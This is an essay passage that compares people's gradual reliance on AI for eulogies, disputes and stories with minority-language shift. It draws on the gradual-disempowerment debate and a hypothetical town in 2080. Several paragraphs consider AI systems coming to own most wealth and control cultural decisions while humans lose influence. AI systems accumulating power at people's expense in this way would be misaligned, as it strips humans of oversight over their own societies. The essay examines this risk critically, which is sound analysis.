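Many families take up a majority language because it makes life easier and no single step seems important, and people take up AI for much the same reasons. A man who dreads speaking at his mother's funeral might ask a chatbot to tidy up his notes. The next year his neighbor might have it write the first draft of a eulogy, though neither of them has decided that people in their town should stop writing eulogies.

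Other people's choices add to the pressure to use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, argues that people will probably compete with other people who have AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. A widow who writes the eulogy herself may worry that it will sound clumsy after the polished ones she has heard at other funerals. A minority language declines in a similar way when speaking the majority language gets the neighbors better jobs.

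Children may also accept AI as readily as they accept the language of the playground. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds with home robots within days, though the robots couldn't speak. The children turned to the robots for comfort when their mothers were away. This suggests that they won't find AI's company strange, though it doesn't show that they will let AI settle their quarrels when they grow up.

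Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, nevertheless thinks accounts like Kulveit's underestimate how much people will resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. People also tend to push back when they feel someone is taking away their freedom. These are good reasons to expect conflict over jobs and surveillance, but weaker reasons to expect it over eulogies, because the man with the funeral speech feels helped. People have also resisted language shift, as when Hopi leaders refused to send their children to boarding school, but few protest when their own children prefer the majority language.

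### No other society to join

A family that gives up its language usually joins another human society, and its descendants can gain power there. The Dahalo father's sons could become teachers or members of parliament in Swahili, and a Crow lawyer can argue for Crow land in English. But people can't become AI systems, so if AI systems come to make most of the decisions about culture, people's descendants can't gain power over those decisions in the same way.

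The researcher Matthew Barnett, commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested a more hopeful comparison. Aristocrats lost influence as a class during the industrial revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. He thinks humans could live well on their property, as retired people do today, while AI systems pursue their own goals, much as grown children do. But an aristocrat's grandson could go into business and join the people who were gaining influence. Retired people also depend on younger workers who have parents of their own and expect to grow old. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked why AI systems that managed money better than humans would not eventually own everything.

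Governments may also have less reason to protect people than the comparison implies. Kulveit and his co-authors point out in a conference version of their paper that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than on its citizens' work, has little incentive to represent its citizens.

A majority language also comes from people with bodies and families, so its stories deal with things any newcomer will recognize. AI may be less familiar. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes it as a "new kind of alien coordinating substrate" running through social life, which chooses and passes on ideas in ways that only partly match ours. The paper also says this can benefit people. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that hardly any expert would have considered, and human players learned from it.

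On the whole, this difference makes AI more worrying than language shift, because descendants might lose influence without gaining any elsewhere. But it also makes AI easier on people in daily life, because they stay in their own society, keep their own language, and don't face neighbors who mock their accent or employers who treat them as outsiders.

### Whether anything survives for comparison

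When one community gives up its language, others keep theirs. A Toda family considering raising its children only in Tamil can look at the Kota, who live in the same hills and have kept two languages. But if everyone let AI settle their disputes, nobody could look at people who did without it to see whether they were better off.

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues optimistically that as long as people have most of the money, AI companies will have to supply the culture people want. Some people will choose badly, but they will visibly do worse than others, and later generations will copy those who flourish. Kulveit replies, in his post on the Xhosa, that money and votes don't help people whose preferences have gone wrong: "If the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle."

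Davidson's argument works best for harms that other people can see, such as addiction. It doesn't help much with an unfelt loss, because contented people who lack something may seem to be flourishing. It also requires some people to keep living differently, so that others can copy them.

Kulveit and his co-authors expect disempowerment to be global and permanent. Jedlička thinks AI will spread at different speeds and in different forms because the United States, China and the European Union have different institutions. He is probably right, but those may not be the differences that matter here, since a European who has a closely regulated chatbot write a eulogy still hasn't written it. Small groups that avoid AI on purpose might be better comparisons, like the technology-free reading groups in the Catskills that The Point describes. But people who join such groups are unusual, so we could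 learn little from their happiness about everyone else's.

A loss becomes easier to miss as variety shrinks. AI's effects could therefore be worse than those of language shift, but only if AI spreads nearly everywhere and people use it in much the same way.

### Good records but no heirs

The Barngarla revived their language because they still considered themselves Barngarla and wanted it back, and they had an old dictionary to help them. Anyone who wanted to revive practices that AI had displaced would have far better records. Libraries hold millions of speeches, letters and novels from before 2022, and there are recordings of real funerals and arguments.

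They would also have an easier task. Nobody can speak Barngarla without learning it from someone or something, but two neighbors who have always relied on AI already share a language and could try to settle a quarrel themselves tomorrow. They would probably do it badly at first, since they can't learn when to stay quiet from transcripts of old arguments.

Recovering a practice lost to AI, such as writing eulogies, would be easier than recovering a language, but descendants may have less reason to try. A Barngarla woman can say that the language belonged to her people and that a government took it from them. People who once wrote their own eulogies were not a distinct people with a name or flag. Their descendants are everyone, so no particular group would feel that the practice was theirs to recover, and recovery would be less likely to begin.

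### People who remember

Language shift usually takes generations, so few people can compare life with and without the old language. AI can change what people do much faster. A woman who has written speeches for thirty years can hand the job to AI within a month, and she will know from experience what she gained and gave up.

This speed makes the loss easier to detect and reverse, because researchers can ask people who remember, and those people can teach the young. It also means more people will live through the change and perhaps grieve over it, whereas a slow shift might not have disturbed most of them.

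The opportunity to ask people who remember life before ChatGPT won't last. Someone who was 20 when it appeared in 2022 will be 88 in 2090. It also matters whether people talk about what they remember, as it seemed to among young Native Americans. And people can forget how much they enjoyed doing something, or decide it was never worth the trouble. Even so, a society that wants to know what AI is displacing has decades to ask, and few communities had that long after their language began to decline.

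### A town that has never done without AI

In a hypothetical town in 2080, the grandchildren, now young adults, have never settled a dispute, written a eulogy or chosen a story without an AI system. When two neighbors quarrel over a fence, each tells the system their side, and they nearly always accept the settlement it proposes. When someone dies, the system interviews the family and writes a eulogy that makes people cry. Every evening it picks a story that each person enjoys. Feuds are rarer than they used to be, and the grandchildren say they are content. Ruth, who is 85, remembers when people did these things themselves and neighbors who quarreled would send for her.

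If an unmissed loss harms nobody, the grandchildren are fine. Their parents adopted the system willingly, and the grandchildren have full lives and no complaints. Sahoo accepts that a community might legitimately choose such a culture, even if every measure showed its people losing influence. Whether the grandchildren are fine depends on whether their contentment reflects their own judgment. If they wondered whether to rely on the system less, they would probably ask the system. Swahili schools may also have taught the Dahalo father's sons to be proud of Swahili, but the sons could discuss it with their father in a language the schools did not control. One test would be for some grandchildren to spend a year without the system. The view that they are unharmed would be much more convincing if they then returned to the system gladly than if they had never tried anything else.

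If you think descendants can be harmed without knowing it, it matters what else the grandchildren still say in their own words. In Nowak's argument, the great-grandchild has little to complain of because she still chooses her own words in her new language. Ruth's granddaughter Maya may be worse off. If she still teases and comforts her friends without help, the missing eulogies hardly matter. But if the system also drafts what she says to her friends, they know her less well than they think, and unlike the great-grandchild, she has no other language in which she chooses her own words.

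The non-identity problem applies to Maya too, because she would probably not exist if the town had rejected AI before her parents met. But she could have learned to do these things during her own childhood without becoming a different person. Ruth could have taken her to a quarrel and shown her how to calm people down. Every child could have the same opportunity for as long as someone in the town knows how to do it, even after the last speaker of a language has died.

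Whether the change harmed the people who came before depends on what they wanted. Ruth has lost the thing she was best at, even though everyone still understands what she says. If her late husband hoped that his grandchildren would run the town's affairs themselves, Feinberg would say that the change harmed him. But a man who spent forty years feuding over a fence might have been delighted that his grandchildren would never have such a feud. In 2080 some of these people are still alive and can say what they hoped for.

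On Patten's account, who controls the system matters most for the town as a community. If the town council decides how the system handles quarrels and changes it when people object, the town's culture continues in a new form. If a company on another continent makes those decisions, the culture is fading, even if the town keeps its accent and its summer fair.

The world might also have lost something, whatever happened to the town. Suppose that, by custom, the oldest rival of the dead person gave the eulogy in Ruth's town. The loss is small if other towns still do this or have equally odd customs. But if every town now uses the same system and its eulogies are all alike, a whole art may have ended, and people who value such things for their own sake have reason to regret it, even if the grandchildren are content.

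### Every generation complains about the next

Ruth might just be feeling the dismay that old people have always felt. More than 2,000 years ago, the historian Livy lamented the "process of our moral decline" in Rome, and *The illusion of moral decline* (2023) quotes him as one of many people across history who thought their society was getting worse. *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* (2022) found that older people were more likely to think the young were declining in several ways, including hard work, respect and love of reading. For intelligence, the link with age was too weak to rule out chance. If people have always felt this way, their dismay is poor evidence that anything is wrong.

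The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023) that our descendants would soon have very different values even without AI, because cultures change at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He thinks that if people in the past had understood which changes were coming, they would probably have voted against most of them, including many we now consider progress.

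This is a good reason to distrust a general feeling that the young are getting worse, but not much reason to distrust specific claims that anyone can check. Old people on the Isle of Man who said that Manx was dying were right. Whether Maya has ever written a eulogy is also a matter of fact, and doesn't depend on Ruth's age. But Ruth's age might distort her judgment that the change is bad.

Maya's approval of the change is not reliable either. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers Hanson that nearly everyone is glad to have ended up with their own values rather than someone else's. If we created beings who wanted to fill the world with suffering, they would be glad that we had not made them kinder. Descendants' satisfaction with how they turned out is therefore weak evidence that they turned out well.

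Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether earlier people would approve if they understood the change and had time to reflect. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have changed his mind if someone had explained why it was wrong. If so, abolition was progress even by his standards. Maya can put the question to Ruth directly, which is no longer possible with Aristotle. Maya could explain how the system works and what she does with the time it saves. Ruth could take her to see two neighbors who want to try settling a quarrel without the system. If Ruth still thought Maya was missing something, she could at least tell her what it was.
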